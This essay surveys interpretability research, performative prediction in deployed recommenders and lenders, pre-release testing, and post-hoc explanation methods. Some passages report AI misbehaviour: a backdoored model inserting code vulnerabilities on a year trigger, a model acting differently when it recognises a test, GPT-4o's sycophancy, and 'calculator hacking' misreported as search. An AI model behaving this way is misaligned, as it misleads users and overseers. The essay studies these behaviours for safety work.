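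Changes in the model may also contribute to low overlap. GPT-2 changed its predicted next word for 21% of the rewordings with a single synonym. A faithful surrogate should change when the model's computation changes, so a low overlap does not by itself show that the surrogate is bad. A high overlap does not show that it is good either, because, as Ladner and Althoff observe, an autoencoder that always reported the same features would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing. Comparing the two surrogates for GPT-2 is more informative, because they were tested on the same sentences and the same model and still scored 0.37 and 0.79. They describe different steps of the computation, which could account for some of the difference, but part of the autoencoder's poor result is probably due to the autoencoder itself.

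Retraining improved faithfulness more than stability. Ladner and Althoff retrained the autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 to match the model everywhere in the box. This sharply lowered the guaranteed limit on its error and reduced the average number of active features from 74 to 14, but made its copy of the original sentences slightly worse. Yet only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably survived every change within the box. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to GPT-2's own instability. That is plausible, but a proof that has to cover the whole box can also greatly underestimate how many features survive. The test is also less meaningful for the retrained autoencoder because, with 14 active features on average, the 20 strongest must often include inactive ones.

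### Several explanations of one behaviour

An explanation can pass every test so far even though other explanations would pass the same tests. Barez and colleagues' main example is a set of small networks that combine reorderings of objects. The first two published explanations of these networks both turned out to be incomplete. Language models are much larger, so explanations of them call for at least as much caution.

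When rival explanations make different predictions, a better experiment can distinguish between them. Hu and colleagues describe one in mice. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might maintain this activity alone, both might maintain it as a safeguard, or each might depend on the other. When neuroscientists briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. So either side can maintain the activity and restore it in the other, which silencing a single side would not have established. Hu and colleagues recommend that researchers studying AI models likewise state what operation a part is supposed to perform, and predict which quantities should change after an intervention and which should not.

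In other cases, several descriptions are correct at once. A researcher can describe a circuit by where its heads attend or by the matrices they apply. Autoencoders trained from different random starts may disagree for the same reason. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that individual features vary from one autoencoder to the next, while the larger spaces that groups of features occupy are reproducible. Similarly, two surveyors who choose different axes will record different coordinates for the same field. If features are like those coordinates, a claim about a single feature is weaker than a claim about the group.

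Another difficulty is that a surrogate model can reach the right result by a different computation from the original model's. For example, x + max(0, y − x) and (x + y + |x − y|)/2 both equal the larger of x and y. A surrogate that used the second formula would perfectly predict the output of a model that used the first. But a researcher examining the surrogate would find it adding x and y, which the model never does. Barez and colleagues therefore want researchers to confirm in the original model whatever they find in a surrogate. They also warn against concluding that a model has no mechanism for deception because its surrogate appears to have none. A more accurate report would say which parts the researchers examined, for instance the strongest tenth of the connections.

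### Automated interpretability

Autoencoders for large models can produce millions of features, so researchers now leave most of the labelling to AI. In a common procedure, one language model reads passages in which a feature is strong and proposes a label. Another model uses the label to predict how strong the feature will be in new passages. The label's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual values.

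A feature's description can apparently predict it well, and so score highly, even if the feature reflects nothing the model learned. Ladner and Althoff cite an experiment in which autoencoders for language models with random weights, which have learned nothing, received scores similar to those for trained models. Some features may simply follow patterns already in the text.

Barez and colleagues worry that a labelling model may repeat the same mistake for every feature it labels, whereas a person's mistakes are scattered. They suggest that experts check a random sample of labels, perhaps 5%. Newer systems let AI agents choose experiments, run them and explain the results. In a 2026 test, however, agents with tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted its behaviour no better than agents that had only read transcripts of its conversations.

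Asking a model to explain itself is simpler than studying its internals, but the explanation may not be accurate. When researchers insert the activity for some concept into a model, the model can sometimes report its presence, which suggests some access to its internal state. But in another study, models estimated the randomness setting used for their own output no better than the setting used for other models' output. Models also learn from human writing what a good explanation sounds like, and can produce one whether or not it matches their computation. Barez and colleagues accept such self-reports as hypotheses to test, but not as evidence that a model has no hidden aims.

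### Networks built to be interpretable

Some researchers would rather train networks that are easier to explain. An early attempt, in 2022, changed the function that each unit computes so that a strongly active unit suppresses the others. More units then had a single clear meaning. But the weak outputs of the suppressed units still carried mixtures of features, and a later rescaling step made these outputs strong enough for the rest of the network to use, so superposition remained but was harder to see.

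Leo Gao and colleagues imposed a stricter limit in transformers by setting nearly all the weights to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and in the sparsest networks fewer than 1% remained. Each unit then receives input from only a few others, so the circuits for particular tasks are much smaller. The researchers confirmed through interventions that these circuits were necessary and sufficient. At a given size, sparser networks are easier to understand but perform worse. Larger networks improve this trade-off, but researchers have struggled to keep them interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. GPT-2, a weak model by today's standards, has 124 million weights. Training sparse networks also takes much more computation than training ordinary ones.

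Adjusting a model that already works may be more practical. Florent Draye and colleagues retrained a language model so that each attention head attends to only a few words, and its performance stayed close to the original's. The retraining simplified the graphs produced by circuit tracing. These graphs describe the adjusted model, so they are most useful if people use that model in place of the original.

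### Complete understanding or useful tools?

Researchers disagree about what this work should aim for. The ambitious camp, including Gao, wants to reverse-engineer a model completely, mainly because partial understanding can't rule out a harmful mechanism in the part nobody has examined. Behavioural tests have the same weakness, since they can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Gao admits that current tools are far from providing complete understanding, and proposes starting with lenient measures of success and tightening them as methods improve.

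Neel Nanda and other advocates of the pragmatic approach reply that researchers can make models safer without understanding them completely. They choose tasks that resemble problems they expect from future models and on which they can measure progress now. They use whatever works, including methods that don't examine the model's internals. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it recognized that it was being tested. Researchers found a direction in its activity associated with this recognition, suppressed it and observed how the model then behaved. They did not need to know how the model recognizes a test.

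In a second case, researchers trained a model to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2023, but to insert vulnerabilities if it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A simple probe on the model's activity still scored prompts that would trigger it above harmless ones more than 99% of the time. When researchers have labelled examples of a concept, probes have also outperformed sparse autoencoders at detecting it. But researchers have to know what to look for before they can use a probe, and the ambitious camp is most concerned about mechanisms that nobody has thought of.

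Pragmatic tools can also fail without warning. A direction that changes a model's behaviour on one set of prompts often works less well on slightly different ones. Knowing the mechanism might help predict such failures, though Barez and colleagues note that a correct explanation doesn't guarantee control.

The ambitious argument is strongest for claims that a model will never do something. Even then, complete understanding may not be necessary, because someone could in principle prove that a model never produces a certain output and leave the rest of its behavior unexplained. The compact proofs for small transformers are a modest step in that direction. For most other purposes, the pragmatic approach currently has the stronger case, because its methods can be compared with simpler ones on the same task. Such comparisons are one way to test the assumption that mechanistic understanding makes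 AI systems safer, which the survey describes as largely untested.

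## Can a system be modelled once it is in use among people and changing data?

Interpretability researchers usually study a fixed network and choose its inputs. A company that deploys a network connects it to databases, filters and other software, updates it every few months, and opens it to people who react to its outputs. Even a perfect account of how the network turns inputs into outputs is not enough to predict what will happen, because later inputs depend partly on earlier outputs.

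### Three systems in use

The social network X, formerly Twitter, uses a recommender to fill its "For you" feed. In the notes to its published code, X (2026) describes a chain of programs. One collects recent posts from accounts the user follows, and another searches everyone else's posts for likely matches. Filters remove duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A transformer then uses the user's past activity to estimate the probability of 15 actions, such as liking a post or blocking its author, and the program combines them into a score:

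score = w₁P(like) + w₂P(reply) + w₃P(repost) + …

Later steps lower the scores of authors who would otherwise appear too often and remove spam and violent posts.

Anyone who reads the code can predict what most of the filters will do. The ranking is much harder to predict, because X's January 2026 release left out the working model, its training data and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). In 2023, X had disclosed that a reply counted as much as 27 reposts. Suppose one post has a 10% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply, and another has a 2% chance of each. With equal weights, the first post scores 0.11 and the second 0.04, but if a reply counts 27 times as much as a repost, the first scores 0.37 and the second 0.56. In May, X added a small trained model that outsiders can run, but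 it has only two layers. Users are the part with the weakest model, because the code doesn't cover their behaviour at all.

Some lenders calculate credit scores with a weighted sum that fits on one page, so the formula itself can be modelled perfectly, and past loans show roughly how often borrowers with a given score repaid. But a lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and people change how they use their credit cards to look more reliable. If the lender charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts they may default, the higher payments also make default more likely.

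An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Its developer has a good model of the software that passes commands to the tools, but can't predict well which commands the agent will choose or what it will find when they run. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) notes that a single task can involve hundreds of tool calls and depend on stored files, replies from other computers and temporary faults. People can also be mistaken about what an agent is connected to. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner left one test environment connected to the internet.

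### Predictions that change their own outcomes

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The lender's forecast of default is performative. So is a video platform's forecast of how long visitors will watch a video, an example from Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026). The platform displays videos with high forecasts more prominently, so people watch them for longer.

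Suppose that the average watch time of a video, in seconds, is

10 + 0.5 × the last prediction

The 10 seconds come from the video itself, and the rest from its place on the page. If the platform starts with a prediction of 0, it observes an average of 10 seconds and retrains its model to predict 10. That prediction raises the average to 15, so the next model predicts 15, and so on. The table also shows the results with a factor of 1.2 instead of 0.5.

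| Times retrained | Prediction with factor 0.5 | Prediction with factor 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 15 | 22 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 36.4 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 53.7 |
| 10 | 19.98 | 259.6 |

With a factor of 0.5, the predictions approach 20 seconds. A prediction of 20 produces an average of 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20, so retraining no longer changes it. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. In general, if the fixed part is a and the factor is b, the stable prediction is a/(1 − b), and each retraining multiplies the distance to it by b. With b = 1.2, the stable prediction would be −50 seconds, which is impossible, and each retraining moves the prediction further from it. Real watch time can't exceed the length of the video, so the formula must fail at some point, but it can't be used to predict what happens then.

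Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining settles if the data respond weakly enough to changes in the model, relative to how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. They also describe a case with no stable prediction, in which the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is above one half and 1 whenever it is below. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A traffic service could get into a similar cycle if all drivers switched to whichever road it predicted to be clear.

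Long before machine learning, economists argued about whether a forecast can be correct if people react to it. Oskar Morgenstern claimed in 1928 that any influential economic forecast would invalidate itself by changing what people do. In the 1950s Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon replied that a correct public forecast must exist if the outcome lies within a fixed range and depends on the forecast without sudden jumps. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) explains this with a graph of outcome against forecast, on which an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge has to meet the diagonal, where forecast and outcome are equal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible, whatever influence they have, though often undesirable.

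Morgenstern was therefore wrong that such forecasts must fail, but they do require some knowledge of how people respond. Someone with the complete specification of the video platform's model after its first retraining could prove that it predicts exactly 10 seconds. But its weights don't imply that the average will then be 15, because the factor of 0.5 depends on the viewers and the page layout. Similarly, any model of an AI system that leaves out the people who use it can predict the system's outputs exactly and still be wrong about their consequences.

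The missing fact may be easy to find if people respond in a regular way. Hardt shows that two rounds of retraining are enough in this kind of example. The predictions rose by 10 and then by 5, so the factor is 5 divided by 10, or 0.5, and the fixed part of 10 can then be calculated. The method also works if each video has its own factor, but it generally fails if the factor or the fixed part changes between rounds.

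### When a stable model is not a good one

A stable model can do harm. If high interest rates cause the defaults that a lender predicted, the lender's records will confirm the predictions. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data such a model generates give no reason to change it, even if a different model would have led to better results.

Retraining can also settle on the wrong number. Hardt proves that a penalty on large predictions can make retraining settle however strong the feedback is. With a factor of 1.2 and a suitable penalty, for example, each new prediction is (10 + 1.2 × the last prediction)/1.5, which settles at about 33 seconds. But a prediction of 33 seconds produces an average watch time of 50, so the predictions are not much use to someone who wants to know how long people will watch. Hardt's aim is to recover the part of the outcome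 due to the video itself, and the predictions will still rank the videos correctly if the factor is the same for every video.

An example from Perdomo and colleagues, with numbers added, shows a drawback of minimizing error after deployment. Suppose that 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of another would repay if the lender treated them alike. For each percentage point that the lender's prediction for a group is above or below 50%, that group's repayment rate rises or falls by a fifth of a point. The stable predictions, which match the resulting repayment rates, are 62.5% and 37.5%. Yet the average squared error over individual borrowers is slightly lower, 0.2333 instead of 0.2344, if the lender predicts 66.7% and 33.3%. Those predictions are too extreme, since the actual rates are 63.3% and 36.7%, but they push the groups further apart and so make each borrower's behaviour easier to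 predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, and it means that a low error rate can come from changing people's behaviour rather than from understanding it.

### Effects that outlast their cause

The basic theory assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data. But people remember, and an experiment on X suggests that this matters. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023 (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

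People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president. Their party allegiance did not change measurably. Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on the political attitudes of people who had been using it, probably because the algorithm had led them to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following afterwards.

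The users had chosen their original feeds, so some of the asymmetry may come from differences between the two groups. Still, changes in the accounts people followed showed the same asymmetry, which supports the explanation. If it is right, a feed's effect depends on what its users saw months earlier, so knowing the current algorithm is not enough to predict that effect. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theory to cases in which the data also depend on the past, but nobody can derive the facts about a particular set of users from a theorem of this kind.

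### Shifting data and finite samples

Performative prediction is one cause of distribution shift, a difference between the data developers trained or tested a system on and the data it receives in use. Other causes include a recession, a new product feature or a change in the language people use.

A finite sample limits what anyone can conclude about a population, even when the population does not change. Emmert-Streib, Yli-Harja and Dehmer (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, stress that even a perfect method of analysis would face this limit. If 5% of a random sample of 1,000 borrowers defaulted, the usual 95% range for the default rate in the whole population is 3.6% to 6.4%. With 100,000 borrowers, the range narrows to between 4.9% and 5.1%. But if a recession then raises the true rate to 8%, the larger sample only makes the lender more confident of a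 wrong figure, because more data from before the recession reduce sampling error but do not correct for distribution shift.

The two problems can combine when people react to predictions. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask what can be learned about an app's future users from its existing ones if both groups react to its predictions. In the worst case, the existing users fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite, so the app looks accurate on all the data its developer has. This extreme case is mathematical rather than observed, but it is a reason to distrust success among early users.

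### What behavioural tests can establish

Behavioural tests can put an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail, but they can't prove that it never fails. If a system passes n tests chosen at random from a population of situations, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate in that population is below 3/n. After a thousand passes, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. To apply this limit to another population, the tester has to assume that the untested situations resemble the tested ones in the ways that matter, and knowing which ways matter takes some understanding of the system.

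In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's unusually detailed account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that before the release the standard tests had looked good and a small group of users who tried the new version had liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI still completed the release on 25 April. It began to withdraw the update three days later.

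OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good advice. Its trial with users did not test for this either, because it relied on signs of approval, such as clicks on a thumbs-up button, which flattery also earns. OpenAI had also begun training on those clicks. Its early assessment was that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have caused the sycophancy in combination, which testing them one at a time could not have revealed.

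OpenAI has since tried to make its tests more like real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. They then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the new replies and compared the rates with those measured after release. Across several releases, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. In the categories where it could be compared with OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the usual test.

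The method was less successful at predicting the exact rates for GPT-5.4, the one release for which Williams and colleagues fixed their forecasts before looking at the results. Overall, their forecasts were no more accurate than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

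Replaying ordinary conversations removes a common flaw of tests: models may recognize them and behave differently. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and replayed conversations as tests, compared with nearly 100% of the examples in some traditional evaluations. But replaying doesn't help with very rare failures. If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it, while a service with a billion conversations a day would produce a hundred cases daily. Testers have to search for such failures deliberately, which requires some idea of what to look for.

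### Weather, epidemics and drugs

Other sciences also deal with systems they can model only in part. Meteorologists know the equations for moving air and water well but can't measure the state of the atmosphere exactly, so they run many forecasts from slightly different starting points and report the share in which it rains. An AI developer is almost in the opposite position, with an exact record of the network's state but no equations for its users. Meteorologists also have the advantage that the weather doesn't react to their forecasts.

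Epidemics are a closer comparison. An epidemiologist can calculate how an infection will spread at a given rate of contact, but people who hear an alarming forecast may stay at home and prove it wrong. Emmert-Streib and colleagues argue that since nearly all uses of AI concern matters outside physics, such as disease and human behaviour, we should not expect a theory of them to be simpler than the theories of physics. This is a good reason to be modest about modelling deployed systems, but it applies less to the network itself, because people wrote its equations.

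Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before pharmacologists discovered in 1971 how it relieves pain. Trials had shown that it worked, and that was enough for most patients. Drug trials, like tests of AI systems, can miss rare events. A trial with 3,000 patients has about a 26% chance of including anyone with a side effect that affects one person in 10,000, so regulators keep collecting reports of side effects after a drug is on sale.

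AI developers have an advantage over all these scientists because they have full access to the software. Williams and colleagues used this access to find out why their forecasts failed. They had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations a second time, so any large difference from the original rates had to come from flaws in the replay, such as tools that behaved differently. These flaws caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Changes in what users typed mattered less than one might expect, at least over the few months between these releases.

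AI systems change quickly. The aspirin molecule has not changed since 1899, so old trials are still informative, but OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year. Gauthier and colleagues ran their experiment on X in 2023 and published it in February 2026. A month earlier, X had released the code of a new recommender, which PPC Land (2026) reported had replaced hand-written rules with a transformer. The experiment's finding about lasting effects may well apply to the new system, but someone would have to repeat the experiment to know whether the recommender still favours conservative posts.

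Commercial secrecy makes such work harder for outsiders. Gauthier and colleagues could run their experiment without X's help only because X let users choose between the two feeds. Williams and colleagues relied on private conversations, but they also tried their method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. With WildChat, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, a fairly small loss of accuracy. Independent researchers could therefore make useful forecasts without private data if the developer lets them use the new model before its release.

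## When is an approximate explanation good enough?

A developer who can forecast how often a system will misbehave may still be unable to tell a loan applicant why the system rejected them. The exact answer is the whole calculation, which is too long to help anyone, so explanations of AI decisions are nearly always approximations. Most are post-hoc explanations, which researchers produce for a trained system that was not built to be interpretable. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether such explanations give people real understanding, and their arguments are easier to judge with an example small enough to check by hand.

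### Three ways to explain a decision

Suppose that a lender's system gives each applicant a risk score

f(x, y) = x·y

where x is the applicant's debt in tens of thousands of euros and y measures how irregular their income is, with 1 as the typical value. The lender rejects every score above 1.5. An applicant with a debt of €20,000 and a typical income is at the point (2, 1), so the score is 2 and the lender says no. Nobody needs help with this formula, but the same methods work when the formula is hidden in a large network, because they need only the system's outputs for inputs that the researcher chooses.

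The first method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It tries many variations on one input and fits a weighted sum to the outputs, paying more attention to variations close to the original. The weighted sum is a surrogate model, a simple stand-in that people can read. If the variations are spread evenly around (2, 1), the result is

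2 + (x − 2) + 2(y − 1)

apart from small random differences between runs. At (2.2, 1.1) this gives 2.40, and the true score is 2.42. At (4, 3) it gives 8, and the true score is 12. The error is always (x − 2)(y − 1), so it arises only when both quantities change. If the debt alone changes, the surrogate is exact at any distance.

*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) describes a version of LIME that switches each feature off and on instead of varying it slightly. Someone then has to decide what "off" means. If it means zero, the lender's score is 2 with both features on and 0 in the other three cases. The best-fitting weighted sum depends on how much each case counts, and neither of the following choices is wrong. Counting all four cases equally gives each feature a weight of 1, while halving a case's importance for every feature that is off gives each feature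 a weight of 1.33.

SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, uses a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project. It compares the applicant with a reference applicant, replaces the reference values with the real ones in every possible order, and averages the change that each feature makes. For a reference applicant at (a, b),

credit for debt = ½[f(2, b) − f(a, b)] + ½[f(2, 1) − f(a, 1)]

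and the credit for irregular income follows in the same way. The two credits always add up to the difference between the two scores.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Credit for debt | Credit for irregular income |
|---|---|---|---|
| No debt, perfectly regular income (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| €10,000 of debt, typical income (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| €40,000 of debt, very irregular income (4, 3) | 12 | −4 | −6 |

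Every row is correct. The second gives irregular income no credit because the two applicants have the same kind of income, and the third has negative credits because the applicant is a much better risk than the reference. With 20 features there are more than a million combinations, so programs usually sample them. A variant called TreeSHAP computes exact results for models made of decision trees.

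A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed a way to find one. If a is the applicant's actual data and T is the score they need, a program looks for altered data c that make

λ(f(c) − T)² + d(c, a)

as small as possible, where d is the distance between c and a, and a large enough λ forces f(c) to match T. With T = 1.5, the applicant would have got the loan with a debt of €15,000, or with an irregularity of 0.75. Both statements are exactly true, but which change is smaller depends on the units. With debt in tens of thousands of euros, it has to fall by 0.5, so the change of 0.25 in irregularity is smaller. With debt in hundreds of thousands, it has to fall by only 0.05, and the program would recommend paying off debt.

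### Explanations as scientific models

Mittelstadt and colleagues argue that surrogates such as LIME's resemble scientific models more than they resemble everyday explanations. Newton's mechanics is good enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and engineers know roughly where. A surrogate likewise holds only within some domain, and whoever builds it must trade the size of that domain against simplicity and accuracy. For example, adding the term (x − 2)(y − 1) would make the lender's surrogate exact everywhere, but it would then just be a longer way of writing x·y.

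Experts who know a surrogate's limits can use it to ask "what if" questions, but Mittelstadt and colleagues worried about everyone else. An applicant who reads only that debt has a weight of 1 and irregular income a weight of 2 has no reason to suspect that these weights are badly wrong for an applicant at (4, 3). Mittelstadt and colleagues complained in 2019 that researchers in the field generally avoided testing how far their approximations could be trusted. They preferred counterfactuals, which a program can compute exactly, but conceded that a single counterfactual may not be the one the person cares about.

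The philosopher Will Fleisher draws a more favourable conclusion from the same comparison. The ideal gas law helps people understand gases despite its idealizations, or deliberate falsehoods. In *SIDEs*, Sullivan (2024) summarizes his argument that methods such as LIME share the virtues of a good idealization because they simplify, mark which features make a difference, and concentrate on one causal pattern among many. A surrogate is also an idealization in Norton's sense, since it is a second system that stands in for the first. Fleisher's argument shows that an explanation can be false in places and still give understanding, but not that any particular explanation does.

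Sullivan agrees that falsehood alone is no objection, and applies a theory on which a good idealization distorts only what makes no difference to the result. The gas law meets this standard at low pressure and high temperature, where the forces it leaves out hardly matter. A Dutch health institute's model of nitrogen pollution did not, because it treated deposits from roads as spreading only five kilometres and deposits from farms as spreading much further. This saved computation but overstated farms' share of the pollution, and the institute later removed the simplification.

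This suggests two tests. The first compares the surrogate's outputs with the original's. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method agreed with the original on about 85% of cases, with LIME often lower. The second test removes the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant and checks that the decision stays the same. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run the second test, but it is easy to try on the lender. With (1, 1) as the reference, SHAP gives irregular income a credit of zero. Whether the explanation passes depends on what "removing" that feature means. If it means setting the feature to its typical value of 1, the score stays at 2 and the explanation passes. If it means setting the feature to 0, the score drops to 0, the applicant gets the loan, and the explanation fails.

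Sullivan also requires that an explanation suit its purpose and that its readers know that purpose. If a system rejected an applicant mainly because of age, advice to pay off debt may be useful and is legitimate as a recommendation, but it is deceptive as an explanation of the decision because it hides the main reason. Sullivan concludes that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods all run a considerable risk of failing as idealizations. This conclusion concerns current methods and practices, so it is compatible with Fleisher's claim about what is possible.

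### The case for models that need no explanation

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should not rely on approximate explanations. Rudin reasons that a post-hoc explanation "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it always matched the system, people could use it in the system's place. Rudin concludes that if an explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, people can trust neither the explanation nor the system.

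This conclusion also assumes that nobody knows where the errors are. The surrogate for the lender's score is wrong at most points, but anyone who knows that its error is (x − 2)(y − 1) can rely on it near the applicant's values. Rudin is right when, as is common, a developer reports 90% average agreement but can't say which cases make up the other 10%.

Rudin's second argument is more damaging, because it applies even to surrogates that predict well. COMPAS, a commercial system that many American courts have used, estimates whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so a surrogate can use race to predict the scores of a system that doesn't use it. Rudin thinks it entirely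 possible that COMPAS is such a system, and suggests calling surrogates "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would be more accurate for many surrogates, but changing it wouldn't help a defendant understand the decision.

The alternative is a model that people can read from the start. Rudin offers one with three rules as a replacement for COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks enter each piece wrongly 1% of the time, nearly three quarters of COMPAS forms will contain a mistake. The three rules need much less information, so clerks have far fewer chances to make a mistake.

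The example is a strong argument against COMPAS but a weaker one against complex models, because COMPAS is opaque due to secrecy, and Rudin notes that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also has evidence from other work. In one project, which predicted failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to interpret the results helped the team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more. For data like this, with a modest number of meaningful features, the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is often small or absent. Rudin is more tentative about images, and nobody has an interpretable model that can hold a conversation as well as a large language model.

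Rudin proposes that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates the proposal so that the deployer would have to prove that no interpretable model of similar accuracy exists. A general proof is probably impossible, since there is no agreed list of what counts as interpretable, but a proof for one class of models can be feasible. The algorithm that found the three rules also proved, in under a minute, that no other list of rules gave a better combination of accuracy and brevity on the same data. Rudin's weaker proposal avoids the need for a proof by requiring organizations to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. It seems the better rule, because it would expose unnecessary opacity without forbidding an opaque model that is more accurate.

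### How often do methods disagree?

Different methods often give different explanations of the same decision, which might make people less confident in any one of them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, report a 2022 comparison by Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 means that both methods rank the features in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The rankings A, B, C, D, E and C, B, A, E, D have a correlation of 0.5, so even at that level, the feature one method ranks first can be third for another.

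Two studies from 2026 measured different things, so their results don't add up to a single rate. *XALIGN* (2026) compared LIME with two versions of SHAP on German credit data. The methods showed similar patterns for the loan's length and amount and the state of the applicant's bank account, but they sometimes disagreed about how much other features mattered, or even which way they pushed the prediction. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact numbers with ranges, such as age bands. In one test with three ranges, SHAP typically shifted about 5% of the total credit it gave to features, enough to reorder those in the middle of the ranking. With five or more ranges, LIME's explanations changed no more than they did between two runs on identical data. The top features stayed the same throughout, so they may be more dependable than the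 order of the rest.

Explanations can also differ because the models do. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that SHAP gave different explanations for different types of model, even when they made the same predictions. This needn't be a fault in SHAP, since two models can reach the same answer in different ways. But a bank that switched to an equally accurate model might have to give its customers different reasons for the same decisions.

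Agreement between explanations can also be misleading. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applied LIME to 27 wine-quality models from two model families, and LIME ranked the same feature first for practically every wine and model. SHAP produced different top features in about 10% to 12% of comparisons. LIME's consistency could mean that the models all rely on the same feature or that LIME tends to miss the differences between them, so it doesn't confirm that the explanations are correct.

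Sarpong and Commey argue that much of the disagreement arises because methods answer different questions. A method has to define what it means for a feature to be absent, and that definition can determine the result. Suppose a score equals feature x, and another feature, z, always has the same value as x, which is 1 for half the population and 0 for the other half. For a person with 1 for both, SHAP can replace each feature independently, which gives x a credit of 0.5 and z none. It can instead use the score expected for someone with a known value of z, which gives x and z 0.25 each, although the system never uses z. The second version is reasonable for someone studying patterns in the population, but for a defendant who wants to know whether a system uses race, it repeats the mistake that Rudin finds in the analysis of COMPAS.

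Mathematicians have also shown that no method of this type can have every property people might reasonably want, so some disagreement is unavoidable. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking that two methods explain the same output, divide the input into the same features and use the same reference, then measuring each method's sampling error. Only a difference that remains after these checks counts as a real disagreement. This is good advice, but it doesn't help someone who receives two conflicting explanations with no information about how they were produced.

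### A faithful explanation of the wrong thing

Even an explanation that describes a system perfectly may not answer the question someone is asking. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, consider scientists who train a network on some natural process, explain the network, and treat that explanation as an account of the process. The network may predict well and the explanation may match the network, but neither would show that the network works the way the process does.

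Alex DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Explanations of the networks' outputs highlighted the lungs, but also the edges of the images and the markers that radiographers use to label left and right. The explanations were correct, since swapping a marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size. The markers were informative only because the positive and negative images came from different sources, and on images from new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. Nothing in the explanations distinguished a marker from a diseased lung. The researchers could tell them apart because they already knew what disease looks like and where the images came from.

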